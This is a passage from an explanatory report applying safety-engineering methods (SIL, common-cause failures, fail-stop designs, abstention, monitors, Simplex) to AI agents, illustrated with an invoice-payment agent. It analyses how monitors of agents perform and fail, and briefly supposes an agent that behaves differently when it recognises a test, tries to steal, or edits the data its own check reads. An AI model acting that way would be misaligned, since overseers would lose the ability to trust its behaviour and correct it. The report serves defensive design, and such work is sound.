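A second device that can do the job alone helps a great deal if the two fail independently. The chance that both have failed is then about $(\lambda t)^2$ at time $t$ after a test, which averages to $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$, or 0.000033. But the pair can also suffer common-cause failures, for example if their cabinet floods or a technician miscalibrates both on the same visit. Engineers usually assume that a fraction $\beta$ of failures is of this kind. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, another set of slides, treats the common cause as an extra component that can defeat the whole arrangement by itself. For two devices this gives

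$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{((1-\beta)\lambda\tau)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

With $\beta$ at 5%, the first term is 0.00003 and the second is 0.00025. The total is 0.00028, nearly 90% of it from common-cause failures. Adding a third device reduces the first term to almost nothing but does not change the second.

For comparison, safety integrity level (SIL) 4 covers PFD values from 0.00001 to 0.0001, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, and each lower level allows values ten times as high as the level above it.

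| Arrangement, tested yearly | PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| Two devices, fully independent | 0.000033 | SIL 4 |
| Two devices, 5% common-cause failures | 0.00028 | SIL 3 |
| Three devices, 5% common-cause failures | 0.00025 | SIL 3 |
| Two devices that always fail together | 0.005 | SIL 2 |

The last row is the most relevant to proposals to have one copy of an AI model check another. If both copies make the same mistake on the same invoice, the second copy adds to the cost but doesn't catch the mistake.

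The value of $\beta$ therefore matters more than the number of devices. In a project for the petroleum industry, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) derived values for it from operating experience with safety equipment, reported in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. No comparable record exists for AI agents, so a designer who assumes 5% for two agents built on one model is guessing, and the guess is probably too low.

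More frequent testing is often cheaper than more equipment. Testing the single device monthly would cut its PFD to about 0.0004, nearly as low as the pair's with yearly tests. But the test has to exercise the function that the emergency will need. The engineer at Nantes tested the train's hand brakes while the air brakes were also on, so the test didn't show that the hand brakes could hold the train alone. Similarly, halting an idle agent doesn't show that the stop works on one that is halfway through a hundred payments.

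Repairs can also undo the benefit. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, which ignores common-cause failures, hidden failures give a pair of devices a PFD of 0.000026. Disconnecting both devices for a month whenever a test finds a fault, while the plant keeps running, adds 0.00146, more than fifty times as much. Stopping the plant during the repair adds nothing. A company that takes its payment check offline for maintenance should likewise pause the agent.

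The PFD suits devices that have to act less than about once a year. For equipment in constant use, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures instead. At SIL 1, the lowest level, the limit is one per 100,000 hours. The invoice agent's check receives 10 wrong proposals an hour and misses 4 of them, which is 400,000 times the limit. Protecting 500-dollar payments doesn't require SIL 1, but an agent with the same error rate could not serve as a safety function where people could get hurt.

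### Why software doesn't fit, and learned models fit even less

These formulas assume random hardware failures at a steady rate. This assumption roughly holds for a hundred valves, which corrode at different speeds and fail on different days. Software failures are systematic, so a hundred copies of a faulty program all fail on the same input, and reinstalling the program doesn't help.

A systematic failure can still have a frequency, but it depends on how often the triggering input occurs. For this reason, IEC 61508 mostly deals with software by prescribing how engineers should specify, write and test it. Lundteigen and Rausand note that reliability calculations usually omit software failures. They also cite a Norwegian petroleum industry handbook, according to which random hardware failures are only a limited fraction of the failures operators experience. A PFD of 0.00028 therefore leaves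 out much of what goes wrong, even in a conventional shutdown system.

Conventional software has a specification to test against. The structure of its code also partly corresponds to the problem it solves, so testers can check it branch by branch. TR 5469 notes that most systems learned from data lack this correspondence. Fixing them is also less predictable, because training examples added to address one risk may change how the model handles another. Engineers therefore can't deal with the risks one at a time.

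IEC 61508 applies its more generous limits only to simple elements. An element counts as simple if its failure modes are well defined, engineers can completely determine how it behaves under fault conditions, and there is good data on its failure rates. A valve may qualify, but a large language model meets none of these conditions.

The agent's surroundings also change. When a supplier redesigns its invoices, or the company expands into a country that writes dates differently, the error rate measured last spring no longer applies. Adversaries are a worse problem because they look for failures on purpose. If a forger tries fifty versions of an invoice and the agent accepts one, the forger will send that version again, to every company that uses the same agent. The number of wrong payments then depends on how many times the forger sends it, rather than on the measured rate of 4 per 1,000.

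An overall score reveals little about how often a system's failures are dangerous. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) notes that a buyer can't tell from 75% accuracy on a benchmark whether the remaining failures are random or systematic, recoverable or catastrophic.

### What a run without failures proves

Engineers who can't analyse a system's internals can still test it and count its failures. Suppose an agent completes $n$ trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

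For example, if an agent makes 750 correct payments in a row, the upper bound on its rate of wrong payments is 4 in 1,000, because an agent with that error rate would have only a 5% chance of making 750 payments without a mistake. If one of $n$ payments is wrong, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

The rule is most useful for showing how much testing a strong claim needs. To show that fewer than one payment in a million goes wrong, the company would need 3 million correct payments in a row. The 20 copies could make these in 125 days, but checking them would take clerks 150,000 hours at three minutes each. SIL 4 requires a continuously used function to have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 34,000 years of failure-free operation, and even a thousand units running side by side would need 34 years.

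These figures hold only if the trials are representative. TR 5469 says that statistical testing in general gives a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper limit, and that the interval depends on the test data being sufficiently similar to the data in service. Three thousand invoices from one supplier are closer to one trial repeated 3,000 times than to 3,000 independent trials. No sample of ordinary invoices represents a forger's next attempt. Trials are also unrepresentative if the agent can recognise a test and behaves differently in it.

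The result also applies only to the version tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that engineers must document any change to the model, its instructions or its tools and retest whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold. A company that updates its agent every month would replace the version being tested before a 125-day test finished.

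Finally, the rule bounds only how often failures happen, not how severe they are. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and warn that with agents a few failures may be catastrophic while most are harmless. The invoice agent's 4 wrong payments per 1,000, at 500 dollars each, cost an average of 2 dollars per payment made. If one in a thousand of those wrong payments were for a million dollars, the average would be 6 dollars. But such an error would occur only once in 250,000 payments, so most tests would miss it. TR 5469 suggests including rare, costly cases in the test data more often than they occur, in proportion to the risk, but this only helps with cases somebody has thought of.

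### What the standards allow AI to do

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by how close the AI is to the safety function. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and may decide by itself | A camera system that stops a press when it recognises a hand |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but doesn't decide | A program that diagnoses faults in that system |
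| B1, B2 | Helps engineers to develop the safety system | A tool that drafts or reviews its code |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A controller that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Outside it, and too well separated to affect it | A display running on a separate computer |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify. For class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report appeared. Deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. The report therefore describes no adequate methods for class III models at levels A to C. At level D the class doesn't matter, because the conventional equipment provides the safety, and the AI may even keep learning while in use.

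The distinction between levels C and D matters a lot, but it isn't always clear. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the system estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that the crew can act early. A separate, conventional controller shuts everything down when the concentration reaches the level at which hydrogen can burn, whatever the AI forecasts. Flehmig and colleagues class the AI as level D. Level C seems to fit better, because the AI is meant to make emergency shutdowns rarer, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. The design is still sensible, because a bad forecast can't block the shutdown.

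By the same reasoning, the invoice agent is at level C even if its check is a conventional program that the agent can't alter, because every wrong proposal is a demand on that check. If the agent could edit the supplier list that the check reads, the agent and the check would not be separate in any useful sense.

Flehmig and colleagues found no finished standard on AI in safety-critical systems, only TR 5469 and a draft successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, the successor still covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a development tool, and it adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples of application. The comment period on a committee draft of that part closed in April 2026.

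Carmakers have more guidance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short even without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI systems and models. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into a permitted error rate for the AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

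*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes satisfying ISO 26262 with a conventional monitor that detects the AI's failures and triggers the safe state. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, which engineers can analyse, but they still need to know what share of the AI's dangerous failures it detects. Measuring that requires a representative sample of those failures, so the earlier difficulty remains.

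### Failure analysis for AI agents

Several groups have listed the ways that agents and other language-model applications fail. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) has fifteen failure modes, grouped under reasoning, input and context, and system operation. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups failures under reasoning, control flow and action, which separates an agent that draws a wrong conclusion from one that doesn't stop when it should. Pan and colleagues describe twelve failure modes at four levels, from a single component to a whole network of agents, and give typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. For unsafe actions, for example, one warning sign is an attempt to use credentials, and one control is an independent gate that the agent can't bypass.

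These lists are useful prompts for an engineer filling in an FMEA, but unlike a list of a valve's failure modes, they don't support a claim that nothing is missing. The categories overlap, and "unsound reasoning" covers an unlimited variety of mistakes. Pan and colleagues also don't give rates for their twelve categories.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, calculate a numerical risk score. They trace a path by which a failure could spread through a system, multiply its frequency, reachability, exploitability, severity and amplification, and divide by the effectiveness of the controls, which is the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. In one example, a bank's agent that handles loan documents receives a corrupted record. Its controls have an effectiveness of 1.339 and leave a 22.3% chance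 of catastrophe within three-quarters of a second, so without them the chance would be about 30%. The final risk score is 966,412.

The inputs are default values that nobody has measured. Karim and colleagues say that the scores are for comparison only, but even the comparison adds little. Their other example, a warehouse robot, scores 2,563,283, which is 2.65 times the score of the bank's agent. The severity and amplification they assumed for the robot, multiplied together, are 2.64 times those for the agent. The other factors almost cancel, so the ranking follows from the assumed severity and amplification. The model is more informative about a single system. When Karim and colleagues weakened the bank agent's controls one by one, weaker detection raised the score most, while weaker response and recovery changed it only modestly. That result also depends on the assumed rates, but the bank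 can use it to decide which rate to measure first.

Measuring a failure rate requires counting opportunities for failure as well as failures. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with reports from self-driving car tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019, in which companies recorded each time a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most of these events, 224 to Zoox's 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per thousand miles (0.593 versus 0.083). Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's showed no clear trend. These events aren't crashes, and the count leaves out hazards that didn't lead to a takeover.

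Public reports of agent failures don't record how many tasks the agents performed, so Pan and colleagues use them to learn about causes, not to estimate rates. A company with its own logs can estimate its failure rate. If the firm with the invoice agent audits 1,000 randomly chosen payments and finds 4 wrong ones, it can put the true rate between 1 and 10 in 1,000. The audit would take a clerk about 50 hours.

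## Detecting an error and halting before it takes effect

A check stops 6 of the invoice agent's 10 wrong proposals before any money leaves. In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out what a computer needs in order to halt before its own error takes effect. Their method compares the outputs of processors running the same program, and assumes that a faulty processor's output will differ from a healthy one's. This works much less well for language models, because every copy of a model may make the same mistake.

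### The fail-stop processor

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed building dependable systems from a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, defines it by three properties:

- **Halt on failure.** The processor halts instead of making a wrong change that other processors could see.
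- **Failure status.** Any other processor can find out that it has halted.
- **Stable storage.** Part of its memory survives the failure, and other processors can still read it.

The first property keeps errors inside the processor, which may compute wrong results as long as it doesn't output them. The other two let a second processor take over the work. The second processor needs a more reliable sign of a halt than silence, because a slow processor is silent too. If two copies of the invoice agent each treat the other as stopped, both may pay the same supplier. The copy that takes over also needs a surviving record of the payments already sent.

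### Building one from ordinary processors

No real processor has these properties, so Schneider approximates one with a group of ordinary processors. The group behaves like a fail-stop processor as long as no more than $k$ of its components fail. It has $k+1$ processors that all run the same program and $2k+1$ that each keep a copy of the stable storage. To tolerate one fault, that means two program processors and three storage processors, which work as follows:

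1. When the program has a result to record, both program processors send it to all three storage processors.
2. The storage processors exchange messages to make sure they have received the same requests. A faulty program processor might send "500 dollars" to one of them and "5,000 dollars" to another. Procedures for settling this are called Byzantine agreement.
3. If both program processors have sent the same result, the storage processors record it.
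4. If one result is missing or different, the storage processors order both program processors to halt. They also set a marker that tells the rest of the system about the failure, and they accept no more results from the pair.

A program processor obeys the order only if at least two storage processors send it, so one faulty storage processor can't halt the pair.

With at most $k$ faults, at least one of the $k+1$ program processors is healthy, and its result will differ from any wrong one. The storage processors can't determine which of two differing results is right, so they halt both of the processors that produced them. The storage has to keep giving correct answers after a fault, which takes a majority of healthy copies, so there must be $2k+1$ copies.

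A company that needs 20 such units and wants to survive one fault would install 21, with 42 program processors. If three storage processors can serve all the units, the total is 45. Running each program on three processors and taking a majority vote would need 60, but the work would continue through a fault without a pause. Halting also takes a healthy processor out of service along with the faulty one. Schneider proposes running diagnostics on both and returning any that pass to service.

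The result only approximates a fail-stop processor, because enough simultaneous faults can defeat any finite amount of hardware. If both program processors produce the same wrong result, the storage processors record it. Schlichting and Schneider therefore aim for processors that behave like fail-stop ones "with high probability". The probability is high only if the processors fail independently.

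This approach doesn't require the engineer to list failure modes. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (1978) also uses it and distinguishes only between failed and working units, because modern chips can fail in very complex and subtle ways. Avoiding the list would be useful for AI models, whose failure modes nobody can list, but the approach assumes that units fail independently, and copies of one model don't.

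### Fail-fast modules

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes a cheaper design that the computer manufacturer Tandem used. Each module is fail-fast, meaning it either works properly or stops. A fail-fast program checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and at the first error it signals a failure and stops. Other modules can also detect a failure when the module's regular "I am alive" messages cease. A spare then takes over within seconds.

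Two copies of each module are usually enough, because a module that stops when it fails can't produce output that conflicts with its partner's. Gray contrasts this with an early mathematical model by John von Neumann, which needed 20,000-fold redundancy because a failure anywhere brought down the whole system. Gray estimates that the more than 2,000 Tandem systems in the data had about 50,000 hardware faults over seven months, and fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. Most of the failures that customers reported came from administration (42%) and software (25%).

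Gray also conjectured that most faults left in well-tested software are "Heisenbugs", which depend on rare coincidences of timing or load and, unlike "Bohrbugs", disappear when the program restarts and retries. A model can make both kinds of mistake. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a retry may avoid a slip, but it won't correct a mistake learned from the training examples, such as reading dates in the wrong order.

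The harness around the invoice agent can be fail-fast in Gray's sense, stopping when it finds a negative amount or a missing invoice number. But a wrong amount in the correct format passes these checks.

### Computers that corrupt data silently

Many large computer systems rely on the assumption that a hardware error will crash or freeze the program. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is no longer true in Google's data centres. About 5,000 chips in a million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, at least ten times the industry's published targets. About 1,000 in a million can corrupt data silently, letting a program finish normally with a wrong result.

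At the median rate, a defective processor gave a wrong output about once every 1,200 hours of checking, and a defective AI accelerator (a chip that trains and runs AI models) did so about once every 1,100 hours. A data centre with 100,000 processors would have about 100 defective ones, and at the median rate they would together produce about two silent errors a day.

These defective chips are hard to find. On one type of server, tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. The rest were found after deployment, mostly through forensic analysis of suspicious events. When Google sent selected chips back to their makers, the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of them.

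Comparing two processors, as Schneider does, should catch most of these errors, since two chips seldom have the same defect. But Mitra and colleagues note that this redundancy uses a lot of energy, time and chip area. Hardware defects are also a minor concern for the invoice agent, because its 20 copies make 10 wrong proposals an hour even on chips with no defects.

### Why a wrong answer doesn't halt a model

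Suppose the company runs the invoice agent as one of Schneider's pairs, so that two processors run the same model on each invoice and the system halts whenever their amounts or account numbers differ. This would catch a defective chip and some random errors. But if the model mistakes a forged invoice for a real one, both processors will probably propose the same payment, and the system will send the money without halting.

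The agent's wrong proposals resemble Byzantine failures in that they look like correct ones. Byzantine agreement doesn't help here because it tolerates arbitrary behaviour from only a limited number of units, and a flaw in the shared weights affects every copy. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Engineers therefore need another way to tell that an output may be wrong.

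### Abstaining when confidence is low

Low confidence in the model's output is one possible sign of an error. With a reject option, as Varshney describes, the model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. Pan and colleagues count abstention as reliable behaviour, not as a failure.

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $L$ the loss from a wrong one and $c$ the cost of asking a person, who for simplicity is always right. Acting on the answer loses $(1-p)L$ on average, so it is worthwhile only if this is less than $c$:

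$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a clerk earns 40 dollars an hour and spends three minutes on an invoice, $c$ is 2 dollars. The threshold is then 99.6% for a 500-dollar payment and 99.996% for a 50,000-dollar payment.

The formula assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 996 in 1,000 of the payments it rates at 99.6% are right. This is very hard to confirm when the stakes are high. By the rule of three, showing that payments at a given confidence are right at least 99.996% of the time would take 75,000 such payments without an error.

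*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) compares several ways of deciding when a model should abstain. Some set a threshold on the model's confidence. Others train the model to decline, ask it whether it knows enough, check whether repeated attempts agree, or consult other models. The paper uses two measures that trade off against each other: the share of would-be mistakes on which the model abstains, and the share of abstentions that prevent a mistake. The first is a form of coverage, and a model that always abstains would score perfectly on it despite being useless.

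Models that abstain more make fewer false statements. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of questions acceptably. Llama gave false answers to 30% and Gemma to 59%, and nearly all of the difference came from Llama's abstentions. But abstaining can also leave many questions unanswered, as when GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of them.

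*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined an instruction to abstain with enforcement from outside the model. With both in place, three older OpenAI models gave false answers to at most 4% of 50 questions, but two of them declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. For those two, the instruction alone reduced false answers to zero.

### How often current models guess

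The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has a test, AA-Omniscience, that asks factual questions in many fields and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

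According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, in its own words and without tools. The November figures for two OpenAI models come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures for Anthropic's and Google's models come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis. The last column shows how many wrong answers each rate would produce in 100 questions if the model failed to answer 40 of them correctly.

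| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | 23.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% | 1.6 |

Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on about 5%, while Argon answered 48% correctly and guessed wrongly on about 2%. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

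The rate also depends on the questions. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported a rate of 15% for Argon on an earlier set. Artificial Analysis (2026) then removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. Argon's rate on the new set was 4%. Figures from before the change are not comparable with those in the table, but they can show how models differed at the time. For example, higher accuracy does not necessarily make a model more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

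These figures don't predict how often the invoice agent will send a wrong payment, because the agent can read the invoice and the test allows no documents. But leading models differ on that test by a factor of more than ten in how often they guess, so a company that relies on abstention should measure it before choosing a model. Abstention also depends on the same model that may be making the error, and a well-made forgery can leave that model both wrong and confident.

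### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A separate program can check whether an input resembles anything the system has handled before. If the inputs are invoices, the program turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar documents get similar lists. It measures the distance from a new invoice to the nearest past ones and sends the invoice to a person if that distance is too great. This partly answers Varshney's worry that a model can be confident about cases far from its training examples, because the program measures how far away each case is.

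A company that uses a large language model usually doesn't know what was in the training data, so it can only compare a new invoice with its own records and decide how unusual an invoice must be to get flagged. If it flags the most unusual 1% of ordinary invoices, the clerks receive 10 extra cases an hour, most of them harmless, such as a first invoice from a new supplier. A forged invoice that copies a real one and changes only the account number will closely resemble the company's records. The method is therefore poor at catching deception, though it catches unusual invoices well when they are honest, and it can't detect mistakes on routine invoices.

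Engineers can also look for changes across the whole stream of inputs. If the share of unusual invoices rises from 1% to 5% in a week, a supplier may have changed its software. Pan and colleagues recommend such monitoring, but warn that successive inputs often depend on one another, which violates the assumptions of simple statistical tests. For example, a month-end batch of forty invoices from one supplier can be mistaken for a real change.

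### Checking one model with another

Researchers have found that the errors of a second model from another company are mostly not independent of the first model's, even though the second model has different weights and may have learned from different data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When two of the actual models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. In a second set of 349 models, pairs gave the same answer to 42% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies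 had made them.

Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation was just as high without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data.

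*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula that shows why this matters for voting. If each of $N$ voters is right with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between them, the variance of the share that are right is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of $N$ votes with equal variance and pairwise correlation $\rho$ has the same variance as the average of $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent votes. The same formula applies to averaged forecasts. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that number above about 1.3. At 0.2, a typical correlation for people, three forecasters are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and the limit is 5.

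*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates how low the error rate of a majority vote can go in a model where a shared random factor affects all the voters. Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, a large enough majority is almost never wrong. If the underlying correlation is 0.5, the majority's error rate never falls below 3.5%, however many voters are added. At a correlation of 1, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single voter.

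Voting can also discard a correct answer that only a few models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On 22 of them, only one to three models were right, so the correct answer could not have won a vote. But all 15 models were wrong on only 5 questions, so their errors were far from identical.

Voting helps when errors are scattered. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking one model's most common answer over repeated attempts at the same school mathematics problems raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. This worked because the wrong attempts failed in different places, while the right ones agreed. Such scattered errors are Heisenbugs in Gray's sense. The gain from voting shrinks as models improve.

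Suppose a second model prepares each of the invoice agent's payments separately, and the harness holds any payment on which the two disagree. If the second model errs on 1% of invoices, independently of the agent, this check catches nearly all of the agent's 10 wrong proposals. But if the second model errs on half of the invoices the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 3 of the 10 go through, only slightly fewer than the 4 that the present check misses.

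A second model that judges a proposal instead of preparing its own has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The judges also marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. A better second check uses different evidence, such as a phone call to a supplier whose account number has changed.

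### Predicting violations several steps ahead

The checks described so far look at one output at a time. An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. It might read a confidential file, write a summary and email the summary outside the company. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a monitor that tries to predict such violations.

The monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its latest action is reversible. Twelve rules map this record to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, reading sensitive data is rated mild, and taking an irreversible network action afterwards is rated violated. The data and tool entries never go down, because the agent can't undo having read a file.

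To estimate how risk develops, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated office and technical tasks. They counted how often it moved from each level to every other in one step and arranged the proportions in a matrix $\mathbf{P}$. The fifth power of this matrix, $\mathbf{P}^5$, gives the chance of reaching a violation within five steps. This chance was 85% from the mild level in communication tasks, but below 5% from any level in system administration and debugging. The monitor uses a separate matrix for each type of task and intervenes when the predicted chance passes a threshold.

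Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on 72 runs they had set aside, 38 with a violation and 34 without. They compared it with a list of forbidden actions and with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, judging each step.

| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Forbidden actions | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
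| Model that also sees the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |

The warnings came 3.7 steps early on average, and each check took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. That would leave time to block the action or ask a person.

However, the much simpler rule of flagging every communication and data-handling task at the outset does about as well. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. The rule would therefore have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The results don't show that following the agent's steps adds much to knowing the type of task.

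The definition of a violation is also crude. An agent that sends an email after reading sensitive data counts as a violator even if it removed the private details, because the monitor doesn't have access to the email's contents. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran each task about nine times and divided the runs at random within each type, so the test runs were largely repeats of tasks in the training data. The monitor's performance on new tasks is unknown.

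Dhodapkar and Pishori also state that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This claim applies to agents that run forever and follows from a model in which risk can rise but never fall. Nearly half of the actual runs finished without a violation, and they acknowledge that the risk within a task's normal length is what matters.

### The cost of false alarms

More than half of the SafetyDrift test runs contained a violation, but violations should be much rarer in ordinary use. If 10 runs in 1,000 contained a violation, a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch 9 or 10 of them and raise about 117 false alarms, so about one alarm in 13 would be real.

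The invoice agent has the same proportion of wrong proposals. Suppose a better detector replaces its check and catches 9 of the 10 each hour. The clerks' workload then depends almost entirely on how many of the 990 valid payments it flags by mistake:

| Valid payments flagged | Flagged payments per hour | Clerk time per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | About 1 hour |
| 5% | 59 | About 3 hours |
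| 11.8% | 126 | About 6 hours |

Even in the last row, six hours of clerks' time costs about 250 dollars and prevents 4,500 dollars in wrong payments. But the company has to employ the clerks, and each of them would see about 13 valid payments for every wrong one. People who rarely find anything wrong tend to stop looking, and the company then loses much of the detector's 90% coverage.

The disruption also depends on how much work each alarm stops. Holding one payment for three minutes does little harm. If every alarm halted all 20 copies for an hour, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would keep the agent idle about half the time. The company should hold single payments on weak evidence, and halt the whole queue only for signs of a shared fault, such as several suppliers' account numbers changing to the same new one.

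## Placing conventional safeguards around an AI model

The checks described so far have to recognise that a model has made a mistake. Engineers can avoid this by restricting what the model's output can do. If the program that sends the invoice agent's payments rejects any above 5,000 dollars, the agent can't make a 50,000-dollar payment, whether it has misread an invoice, accepted a forged one or tried to steal. Such limits are the strongest engineering argument that an AI system can fail safe even though its model can't. Nobody has to predict how the model will go wrong, because safety depends on a conventional program small enough to analyse.

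### The Simplex design

Engineers who build aircraft and robots call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its best-known form, the Simplex architecture. A primary controller runs the machine most of the time. It performs well, but engineers can't fully verify it. A simpler backup controller, which they have verified, can keep the machine safe, although it may have to abandon the task. A monitor watches the machine and hands control to the backup when the machine is about to breach a safety limit.

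The F-16 fighter jet has a ground-collision system of this kind, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues write in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) that flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and that hard manoeuvres can make a pilot faint. The system predicts the aircraft's path, and if that path ends in the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It can do this without determining whether the pilot has fainted or misread an instrument.

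For the same reason, the design should work if a neural network replaces the pilot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the basis for protecting machines with learned components while they run, because realistic systems of this kind cannot yet be completely verified.

### When the backup has to take over

The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at $v = 20$ metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The backup controller can brake at $b = 5$ m/s². Noticing the danger and switching takes $\tau = 0.5$ seconds, and during that time the learned controller might do the worst thing available to it, which is to accelerate at $a = 3$ m/s². The car then needs a distance of

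$$d = v\tau + \frac{a\tau^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

The car covers 10.4 metres before the brakes come on (the first two terms), then needs 46.2 metres to stop from its new speed of 21.5 m/s (the third term). The monitor therefore has to start the switch when the lorry is still 56.6 metres away. A monitor that ignored the delay might wait until 40 metres, the braking distance from 20 m/s. In the worst case, the car would then hit the lorry at about 46 km/h.

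The learned controller affects this formula only through the car's maximum acceleration, which depends on the engine, so an engineer can prove that the car will stop in time without knowing anything about the neural network. But the formula also contains the braking deceleration, $b$, which depends on the road. If rain halves it to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 103 metres, and a monitor that assumes a dry road will switch far too late. The monitor also needs the correct distance to the lorry. A Simplex monitor with wrong information about its surroundings could make the same kind of mistake as Cruise's car.

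### Tests in aviation

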